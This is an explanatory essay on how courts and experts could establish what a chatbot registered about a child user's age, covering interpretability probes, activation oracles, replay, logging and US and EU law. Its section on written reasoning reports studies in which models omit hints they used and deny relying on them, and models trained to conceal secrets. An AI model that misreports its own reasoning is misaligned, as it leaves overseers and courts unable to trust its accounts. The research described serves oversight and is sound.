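Real users rarely state their age at the start or follow a stereotype for six rounds. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues used two collections of real conversations whose participants had described themselves in surveys. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to guess these descriptions from 7,481 conversations in PRISM, the smaller collection. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which here is roughly the percentage of correct guesses. The majority baseline is the score from always guessing the most common group.

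| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Kimi beat the baseline only for gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, usually beat their baselines in the later layers, but not by much. Their best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included, and around 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing gives 50. (These are macro-averaged, so that small groups count as much as large ones.)

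These scores may be low because the models miss cues that are there, or because somebody who asks about an election doesn't reveal much about their education. In Garg's terms, the ceiling may be low as well as the probe's score. The scores alone can't separate the two explanations, though the second probably accounts for a good deal. The participants came through data-labelling platforms, so the results provide little evidence about children.

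The same study appended questions about salaries, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to the conversations. The topic of the earlier chat predicted the answers better than the user's demographic group did. Gemma's salary recommendations for two people differed by about $1,500 on average if they had discussed the same topic and by about $1,680 if they had not. Sharing a demographic group made almost no difference. If a chatbot is more cautious with users who talk about homework, it may be reacting to that topic rather than to any representation of their age.

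### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may read a user's age from activations that don't affect the model's reply. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to alter them while the model runs and check whether the reply changes. Researchers commonly do this in three ways.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations:

x′ = x + N·v

where v is the direction, often a probe's weights, and N sets the strength. Chen and colleagues steered ten layers of their model while it answered 30 questions per attribute. For each question they produced two replies, for instance one steered towards "adolescent" and one towards "older adult", and GPT-4 had to match each reply with its group. Guessing would succeed half the time. With the control probes' directions, GPT-4 succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions, and with the reading probes' on 80% to 93%.

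Some of the changes were troubling. Before steering, the model offered both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. When Chen and colleagues steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. A participant in their study found that the same change shortened a Maldives itinerary from ten days to eight.

The reading probes were better at detecting the attributes but worse at changing the replies. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the direction it finds influences the replies.

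Steering shows that a direction *can* affect replies, not that it did so in a particular conversation. Strong enough steering also creates activations that would never occur normally. When Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández raised the steering strength N, the answers eventually consisted of only the name of the user's group. Moderate steering towards the identity that a user had stated worked well. Steering towards "no information" often made the models mention the stereotyped group even more.

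Ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. If v has length one, the new activations are

x′ = x − (x·v)v

Removing a direction comes closer to answering the question about turn 60, because it tests the effect of something already in the model's activations. If the model declines to plan the fast before the removal and agrees to it afterwards, something in that direction contributed to the refusal, though it may not have been her age. A direction for youth probably overlaps with one for school, so removing it could affect both. If the reply stays the same, the model may still have used her age, because it may have another copy of the fact elsewhere in its activations, or a later layer may retrieve it again from "eighth grade" in turn 3.

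Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher could run turn 60 once with "I'm in eighth grade" and once with "I teach eighth grade", then copy the activations at one layer from the teacher's run into the pupil's. If the model then treats the pupil like the teacher, the copied activations caused the change. But they also carry every other difference between the two runs, such as the mention of a job. This problem is less serious when the two conversations are more alike.

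An experiment by the research organisation Transluce shows that a causal test can mislead. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about what a version of Llama 3.1 had inferred about its user. They then adjusted Llama's activations in small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for example from "female" to "male". Llama's own behaviour also changed when they used a decoder that read all layers, but mostly didn't when they used one that read only a middle layer. Somebody who had run only the middle-layer test might have concluded that Llama didn't use what it had inferred about gender.

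### Putting activations into words

Transluce's decoder answers questions about activations in ordinary language, an approach that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced in *LatentQA*. An investigator could ask this kind of decoder "What does the model think about this user?" without deciding in advance what to look for, whereas a probe can detect only the property it was trained for.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, software adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

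h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, so the added vector has the direction of v and the length of h. The oracle never receives the text of the conversation. It learns from about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involve guessing the words just before or after the saved activations.

To measure errors, researchers need to know the correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used models that had been given a secret through extra training. One set hinted at a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. A third set had learned to answer as though the user were always of one gender, and to deny knowing it.

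Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that an oracle almost always gets the gender task right. This is encouraging because that task is the closest to this section's question, but it has only two likely answers, and the models had learned the gender in training, not from something a user wrote. Torrielli and colleagues therefore studied the secret words, with 6,000 attempts for each of four oracles. The oracles either wrote their answers freely or chose from a list of 20 words, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

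| Model under study | Correct in free text | Correct from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

In free text, the oracles were wrong between 57% and 78% of the time. Many wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". The oracles' stated confidence was useless, and Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the same answer came back was a much better guide to whether an answer was right. When the oracles chose from the list, the half of their answers with the highest calculated probabilities was at least 90% correct. To find a user's age, an investigator could give an oracle a short list of age groups, but the oracle would have to choose one even if the activations contained nothing about age.

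Torrielli and colleagues also discuss other researchers' warning that an oracle may simply reconstruct nearby text from the activations. The secret-word test guards against this because the word never appears in the text, but the eighth-grader's school year does. As with Garg's floor, an oracle that answered that the user was in eighth grade might have recovered the phrase from turn 3 without detecting anything the model had concluded from it.

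Choi and colleagues tested their decoder on real PRISM conversations. For a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, the decoder matched users' self-reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. For the 70-billion version, the decoder's accuracy was 47%, below the roughly 50% that always guessing the most common gender would get on PRISM as a whole. Asking the larger model directly gave 26% or 6%, depending on the format.

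In an arguably more relevant test, they also asked the smaller model to write an imaginary biography and obituary of the user and noted which gender it assumed. The decoder matched this assumption 73% of the time, more often than it matched the user's actual gender. If an adult is suing because a chatbot treated her as a child, her case depends on what the model assumed. For the eighth-grader, a lawyer would want to show both that she was 13, which other evidence can prove, and that the model's activations reflected it.

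Newer work has not removed these problems. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports accurately identifying users' attributes by compressing the activations into a short list of concepts and answering questions from that list. But a fact can be present in the activations without the oracle being able to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) focuses on this distinction and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) is about invented answers, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as an open problem whether what these decoders learn carries over to new cases.

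### What an expert witness could say about turn 60

Suppose the model gave the eighth-grader a plan for a week-long fast, she came to harm, and a court wants to know what the model had registered. An expert would need the exact model and context, and whether those are available depends on what the operator kept. If the model is closed, the expert would also need the maker's cooperation to get the activations. Karvonen and colleagues, who included researchers at Anthropic, trained an oracle for the company's Claude Haiku 3.5, so makers can examine a closed model this way if they want to.

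| Finding | What the expert could say | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads "minor" at turn 60 | The activations resembled those from conversations with minors | A text search for "eighth grade" gives the same answer |
| The probe clearly beats a wording-only classifier on users who never state their age | This model can represent youth beyond the wording | It need not have done so in this conversation |
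| Steering towards "minor" makes the model decline | A stronger signal of youth would have changed the advice | The push was artificial |
| Removing the age direction leaves the reply unchanged | There is no sign that her age affected the reply | The model may have had another copy of the fact |
| Patching in activations from a conversation where the model declined makes it decline here | The copied activations were enough to change the reply | They carried more than the user's age |
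| An oracle answers "about 13" in 18 of 20 attempts | The oracle's answer was consistent | It may have reconstructed turn 3, and oracles are often wrong |

The expert could offer stronger evidence by preparing matched conversations in advance. If the probe returned "minor" for "I'm in eighth grade" and "I turned 13 last month", but not for "I teach eighth grade" or for a novelist writing about an eighth grader, it would be hard to argue that it was only reacting to a phrase. She should also give its error rate on conversations of about sixty turns, because a probe that drifts towards "minor" in long chats would be bad evidence even if it does well on short ones.

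If the probe passed these checks and removing the age direction did not change the reply, she could testify that the model probably represented the user as a minor, but that she found no sign that it used this in its reply. Her testimony would undermine an operator's claim that the school year was no longer in the context. It would not show that anyone at the company knew the user's age.

A probe that found nothing would give the operator only weak evidence that the model had not registered the user's age, because the information could be at another layer or token, or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. An oracle's failure to mention her age would be weaker evidence still, given its blind spots. The expert could say that these tools had not found her age, and how often they find it in similar conversations where it is known to be present.

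## What can logs prove after the event?

The data the operator saved limits what the expert witness can test. It also determines whether anyone can establish simpler facts, such as whether the school year was still in the context at turn 60 and when a reviewer first opened the chat.

### What a full record would hold

For a single reply, a full record would contain:

- every token in the context, including the system prompt, any retrieved memories and any summary that had replaced older turns
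- the reply, along with any reasoning text the model wrote before it
- the exact version of the model, and the settings the software used to pick tokens
- each classifier's score, with the classifier's version and its threshold for a flag
- what each reviewer opened and decided
- the time of every step, measured on one clock

The chat history a user sees contains little of this information. It shows all sixty turns even if the software had condensed the first forty, so a lawyer who found turn 3 might wrongly assume that the model still had it at turn 60. The version of the system prompt is just as easy to overlook.

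Some conversations leave no record with the model's maker. When a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve its logs, the company told business customers on its zero-retention service that the order didn't affect them, because it never stored their prompts or the replies (quoted on Willison's weblog). If a homework app used such a service, the only copy of turn 3 would be whatever the app had kept.

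Logs almost never include activations. A model with 80 layers produces about 655,000 numbers for each token, even counting only one list of 8,192 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, the activations for a conversation of 20,000 tokens would take up about 26 gigabytes, while its text would fit in roughly 80 kilobytes. Storing the activations would make little sense when the same weights and context can produce them again. An operator that may want to examine them later would do better to save the exact context and the model's version.

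### A timeline for turn 60

Suppose the operator's log was unusually good. With invented times and scores, it might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Finding it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:02 | The server stores turn 3, "I'm in eighth grade" | The operator's systems received the fact |
| Monday 17:31 | Software replaces turns 1 to 40 with a summary that includes "user is in eighth grade" | The fact survived the shortening |
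| Monday 17:48:05 | Turn 60 arrives, and software saves the full context it passes to the model | The fact was in context when the model wrote the answer |
| Monday 17:48:06 | A classifier scores the request 0.84 for disordered eating, above its threshold of 0.80 | Software flagged the request, but not the user's age |
| Monday 17:48:11 | The user receives a seven-day fasting plan | The operator's product gave this advice |
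| Tuesday 10:20 | A reviewer opens turns 52 to 60 | A person probably saw the request |
| Tuesday 10:26 | The reviewer opens turn 3 | A person probably saw the age and the request together |
| Tuesday 10:31 | The reviewer restricts the account, giving "likely minor" as the reason | The operator acted on her age |

Monday's entries record only what software did. The eighth-grader can use them to argue that the operator received a notification or should have known her age, but they don't show that any employee was aware of it. By 10:26 on Tuesday the operator probably had notice through its reviewer. The entry at 10:31 is the best evidence of actual knowledge, because the reviewer wrote down the conclusion.

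Nothing that happened on Tuesday shows what the operator knew at 17:48 on Monday. The reviewer's knowledge came too late to meet a duty to give a child safer advice, but in time to meet a duty to delete a child's data. Small errors in the timestamps can therefore matter. A classifier that runs overnight might label its score with the time of the message instead of the time of the scoring, which would make the flag look many hours older than it was.

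A log entry showing that someone opened a page doesn't establish what they read or understood, as with Sulyma's visits to the website about his retirement plan. A log would be much more useful if it recorded which turns were on the reviewer's screen and what the reviewer wrote about them.

In real disputes, the entries often stop partway down such a table. The plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged a user's messages. Flags alone would not show that a person had looked at the messages. By contrast, 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports that OpenAI said it banned the Canadian school shooter's account after an internal flag and considered referring her to the police. Somebody must have seen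 at least part of her conversations to consider a referral.

Human review may also be more common than users think. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If they are right, many more logs would have an entry like the one at 10:20, and a court would have to decide whether those staff were the operator's agents.

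### Running turn 60 again

Replay means running the model again on a recorded conversation. It requires the same weights, the exact context and, for some purposes, the sampling settings. The most important setting is usually the temperature, T, which controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the software picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

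At a low temperature, the software almost always picks the token with the highest score, and it picks lower-scoring tokens more often as the temperature rises.

The expert can study the reply that the eighth-grader got without repeating these random choices, because the log already contains the tokens that the software picked. She can feed the context and the recorded reply through the same weights and compute the activations at every step. If the model wrote reasoning text first, she needs that too, since it was part of the input for the reply. The sampling settings matter if she wants to know how often the model would have given such advice.

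Even with everything saved, two runs may differ slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other users' requests a server is handling at the same time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes asking a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the output should always be the same, and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote parts of the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the server's load, all 1,000 replies matched.

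These rounding differences make it hard to reproduce a reply word for word, but they matter much less for estimating how often a model gives a certain kind of reply. If the model recommends the fast in 64 of 100 replays, the advice was typical of it in that context. If it never does so in 300 replays, the true rate is very likely below 1%, and the expert should check whether she has the right context. An operator could also use such a result to argue that the advice was a rare accident, though even rare replies will occur many times in a product with millions of users.

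Replay can even help to fill a gap in the log. Suppose nobody saved the condensed summary, and the parties disagree about whether it included the school year. The expert can build one context with it and one without it, and calculate how probable each makes the recorded reply r:

ln P(r | with) − ln P(r | without)

If the two logarithms are −212 and −219, the difference is 7, and the reply is about 1,100 times as probable with the school year in the context as without it. That would be strong evidence that the school year was there, as long as the rest of the reconstructed summary is about right. If the reply would have been much the same for any user, the difference is near zero and the method can't show whether the school year was in the context.

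The weights are harder to replace. Companies retire models from their products, sometimes within a year or two, and a lawsuit can take longer. The weights of a retired model may still exist, however. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If a maker has deleted the weights, the expert can only test a similar model, and her results would be weak evidence of how the original responded to this user.

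### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning at turn 60 included "the user is in eighth grade, so she is about 13", the log would show that the model had used her school year to infer her age. Products often show users only a summary of this reasoning, so the operator's copy may be the only full one.

Reasoning that doesn't mention her age is much harder to interpret. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity wasn't the cause.

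Newer models acknowledge hints more often, but unevenly. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on twelve models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an operator that saves only the final answers loses most of this evidence.

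How much an expert can infer from silence depends heavily on these rates. Suppose the expert initially puts the probability that the model used the eighth-grader's age at 50%, and models mention 5% of the facts they don't use. Silence then lowers the probability to 44% if models mention 25% of the facts they do use, and to about 10% if they mention 90%. The expert would need to measure the rate for this model and for facts about users, because a hint in a quiz is quite different from a remark about school.

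METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. But a model can get from "eighth grade" to "about 13" without writing out any steps, so its logs may not show that inference.

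A mention of the user's age in the recorded reasoning doesn't prove that the model used it either, since the model could have written the same plan for anyone. The expert can test this by deleting the sentence about age and letting the model continue from there. If the replies stay the same, the sentence probably made no difference, although the model could still be using the age directly from turn 3.

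### Asking the model what it knew

Someone could also ask the chatbot afterwards whether it had known the user was 13. As with the direct question about her age, a correct answer would show only that the model could still access turn 3, not that it had used that turn when it wrote the fasting plan.

Models also give wrong accounts of their own reasoning. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) found that models denied relying on hints even when asked about them directly, though the experiments showed they had used them. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers added the activations for a concept to a model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. So models may have some access to their own activations,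 but far too little for a court to rely on what they say about their own reasoning.

### Chalmers's thought logging

David Chalmers, who devised the Otto's notebook example with Andy Clark, proposed a more ambitious kind of record, called thought logging, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The log would list an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time. These are attitudes towards a claim, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. For turn 60, an entry might read "17:48:07, belief, the user is about 13, confidence 0.9".

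No current tool can reliably log a model's thoughts. A thought logger would have to find claims that nobody had chosen in advance, so probes alone would not be enough. It would have to record whole claims rather than just concepts, because activity for both "eighth grade" and "teacher" doesn't show whether the user teaches eighth grade or attends it. It would also have to separate what the model takes to be true from what it is only supposing, for example in a story. Written reasoning, which Chalmers considers as another possible source, is unreliable for the reasons above. Researchers would also have to check the log's entries against cases where they already knew the answer, which is difficult when people disagree about whether models have beliefs.

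If thought logging worked, it would show what the model had registered far more directly than any existing log. It would also give the operator a searchable list of everything the model had inferred about its users, including illnesses they had never mentioned. An operator with such a list could hardly argue that it had no practical way to learn that a user was a child.

### Who can get the chats

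In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a federal court in California to keep the shooter's chats secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them in full on December 3, 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that the defendants had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's general right of access, and noted that the media had already published many of the chats. She allowed narrow redactions, including of practical guidance on making weapons.

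The headline slightly overstates the order. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which links to the ruling, explains that the plaintiffs were to file their complaints and most of their briefs publicly on December 8. The complete logs were an exhibit to one complaint, and the parties still had to negotiate and file a further motion about sealing them. Readers need the full text to check OpenAI's accusation that the plaintiffs quote selectively.

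OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that generally prohibits electronic communications services from disclosing what their users write, as *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, though she did not rule out that it could cover chatbots. She also held that OpenAI had not shown that it could not itself consent to disclosure. The Act lets the recipient of a message give that consent. If a court decided that OpenAI was the recipient of what users type, and not merely a carrier, this would help a user who argued that she had told the company her age.

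Corley refused to redact potential sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor". A log can prove that the user said she was a minor and what ChatGPT replied. We would need the reviewers' records to establish whether anyone at OpenAI read her statement.

Police and regulators have their own ways to seek a company's records. CFJC Today reports that a Canadian officer asked an OpenAI lawyer on March 3, 2026 how the company keeps prompts and responses, and that three days later a judge gave OpenAI 14 days to hand over the records of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's two accounts. British Columbia's privacy commissioner also ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge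 shooting* (2026).

### When the chats are due for deletion

A right to see the log is of little use if the operator has already deleted it. The best-known dispute over such deletion is the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting chats that might reproduce their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first denied "wholesale preservation" and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). In May she ordered the company to preserve those chats.

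Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users might want to delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September. While it lasted, pressing "delete" did not remove the text from OpenAI's systems.

The publishers then asked for a sample. OpenAI was willing to supply only the conversations that involved their works, but in January 2026 Stein affirmed an order to produce all 20 million chats in the sample, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Wang had found that the smaller volume, the removal of identities and a protective order gave users enough privacy. A sample like this can show how often ChatGPT does something, but it would be nearly useless to the eighth-grader,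 who has to connect one conversation to one account.

In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. These are allegations, but an operator that can search its logs for newspaper articles can presumably also search them for "I'm in eighth grade". That makes it harder to argue that checking for stated ages would be impractical.

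Under American procedure, a company generally has to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the eighth-grader deletes her chat and her parents complain three months later, routine deletion may already have removed it, and a court would probably not penalise the operator. If the parents write within a week, the operator has to take reasonable steps to keep the chat. When a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a court can order measures to repair the harm, but it can tell a jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

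### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked and spot risks. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets its most detailed logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

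These duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as education and employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk. A homework app that grades pupils might be, but the Act does not require even that app to save its full context or activations for every reply. Six months is also a short time for a family that discovers the harm late.

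### Will a court admit the evidence?

How easily a party can use a log as evidence depends largely on what they want it to prove. A logged message saying "I'm in eighth grade" is easy to admit to show what the user told the operator, because that doesn't depend on whether the message was true. A classifier's score of 0.93 for "minor" can similarly show that the operator had a warning. If a lawyer offers the same score to prove that the user was a minor, it works more like an expert's opinion, and the other side will want to know how often the classifier is wrong.

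American federal courts test experts' opinions under Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee redrafted the proposal in May 2026 after mixed public comments, but decided not to advance it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert, with exceptions for evidence such as convincing validation tests.

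The rule may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether courts need the rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on a probe or a replay, but AI output offered without an expert has no clear rule of its own.

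The draft's explanatory note is still a useful guide to what judges might ask. It tells courts to consider what records a system keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually exclude it unless validation studies show a low error rate. An activation oracle that is wrong more than half the time would fail that test, but a replay with saved weights and context might well pass.

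The same report mentions an older problem that also applies to chatbots. A statement offered to prove somebody's state of mind is relevant only if that person heard it. Turn 3 is therefore relevant to what an employee knew only if a jury could reasonably find that an employee read it, and no employee had read it as of Monday evening.

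## When does an operator know that a user is a child?

An operator may know that a user is a child even if no employee reads turn 3, because some laws on children's privacy and safety take into account information that only software has received. These laws differ in what an operator has to know and in who counts as a child. California is replacing its rules for chatbots, so the eighth-grader's legal position there depends on the date of her conversation.

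### The federal privacy rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites and online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. It covers services directed to children, as well as general-audience services whose operators have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting information from a child under 13. Neither the Act nor the rule made under it defines actual knowledge.

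The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, explains "actual knowledge" in its guidance for businesses. An operator has actual knowledge if its service asks for and receives information that allows it to determine a user's age. The standard example is a date of birth on a registration page. An answer to "What grade are you in?" may also be enough.

The eighth-grader is probably slightly too old for COPPA, since most students in her grade are 13 or 14. Suppose instead that turn 3 had been "I'm in sixth grade", which usually means 11 or 12.

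At a large company, software checks the dates of birth that people enter when they register, and no employee reads them. The FTC still treats the operator as having actual knowledge of a user's age. This is hard to reconcile with the *Intel* decision, in which the Supreme Court held that people don't actually know a fact they are unaware of. *Intel* interpreted a different statute, but the FTC's guidance doesn't bind courts, so an operator could argue that the same reasoning applies to COPPA. If that argument succeeded, COPPA would barely apply to general-audience services with automated registration, which is a good reason to expect courts to resist it.

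The sixth-grader mentioned her school year without being asked. If the chatbot had first asked what grade she was in, to pitch the essay at the right level, her case would be much closer to the FTC's example. The chatbot's questions are part of the service, so the operator would seem to have a weak defense if it replied that the model generated the question and no employee had decided to ask it.

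The FTC's longer list of frequently asked questions covers children who announce their age in a post. An operator may then have actual knowledge if it monitors posts, if a responsible member of its organisation sees the post, or if someone, such as a worried parent, alerts it to the post. Whether "monitors" refers to the company's staff or its systems hardly mattered when moderators did the monitoring, but it matters a lot for chatbots. If running classifiers over conversations counts as monitoring, an operator might have actual knowledge that a user is a child when the user mentions being in sixth grade, even if no employee has read the message. A classifier that estimates users' ages would support that claim much better than one that looks only for threats of violence.

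Under the business guidance, operators of general-audience services don't have to investigate their users' ages, but they must also comply with COPPA if they ask for *or otherwise collect* information establishing that a visitor is under 13. This helps the sixth-grader, because a chatbot that stores turn 3 has collected that information in the ordinary sense of the word. The operator's best answer is probably that a passing remark doesn't establish a user's age, since people also write such sentences in jokes and stories.

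The FTC amended its rule in 2025 and gave operators until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amendments tightened the limits on sharing and keeping children's data but didn't change the actual-knowledge trigger, which is set by statute. They also defined "mixed audience" services, which are directed to children but don't have them as their main audience. These services must find out whether a visitor is a child, by asking or by some other reasonable means, before they collect personal information. A homework app could well be one of these services, and it would then violate the rule if it collected a sixth-grader's personal information without first checking her age, regardless of what it knew about her.

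COPPA can also apply to companies whose services are built into a site or app. According to the FTC, an advertising network has actual knowledge if a site tells it directly that the site is child-directed. By analogy, if a maths app for eight-year-olds told the maker of its model that its users were children, the maker could have actual knowledge about all of them before processing any messages. But for COPPA to apply, the maker would also have to be collecting information directly from the children, and it could argue that it only processes text on the app's behalf.

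### What does "knows" mean in California?

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, dates from October 2025. Its text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. General-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

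An operator has three extra duties towards "a user that the operator knows is a minor", which here means anyone under 18. It must tell the user that they are interacting with AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. None of these duties would have stopped the fasting plan. However, an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation, so when the operator "knew" can affect how much the user can claim.

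The law doesn't define "knows", a gap that the law firm ZwillGen calls "The Age Determination Problem". The word could be read narrowly, to require that the operator be aware of the user's age, or broadly, to include cases where the operator should have known. The textual argument for the narrow reading is stronger, because California's legislature can write a broader standard when it wants one, as it did in its consumer privacy law, which treats a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it. The broad reading fits the law's purpose better, since protecting only known minors gives operators a reason not to find out which users are minors.

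State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, then proposed SB 300, which would have replaced "knows" with "has actual knowledge". People who had read the bill disagreed about what this change did, though it ought to have settled the matter in favour of the narrow reading. In *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that the new threshold "expands" the protections for minors, while the Assembly committee's staff thought it "clarifies" them. The bill's official digest, which GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) reproduces, describes the new trigger as *constructive* knowledge, and so does a letter of support from the American Academy of Pediatrics in California. The paediatricians liked the bill partly because they believed it would stop companies from avoiding responsibility by pointing to a lack of direct confirmation of a user's age, but the bill's text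 did not do this.

The Senate staff's reading is the hardest to understand. Actual knowledge is the strictest of the usual standards, so adopting it could expand the law only if "knows" had meant something even stricter. The industry groups that opposed the bill seem to have read it as the Assembly's staff did. In their letter, as the Assembly committee quotes it, they object to a change from "reasonable measures" to a flat duty to prevent sexual material, and warn of "de facto strict liability". They don't object to the knowledge standard, though companies with millions of unread conversations would surely have objected to constructive knowledge.

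A lawyer for a child could still use SB 300 to argue the opposite. Legislators usually add a word for a reason, so if Padilla had to insert "actual", perhaps plain "knows" covered more. But SB 300 never became law, and courts give little weight to such bills.

### The law that replaced the question

The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to none. On August 30, 2026, an Assembly member had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records that AB 2023, a broader bill on children and chatbots by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, was moved to the inactive file the same day. The two-year session has since ended, so a legislator would have to reintroduce either bill to revive it.

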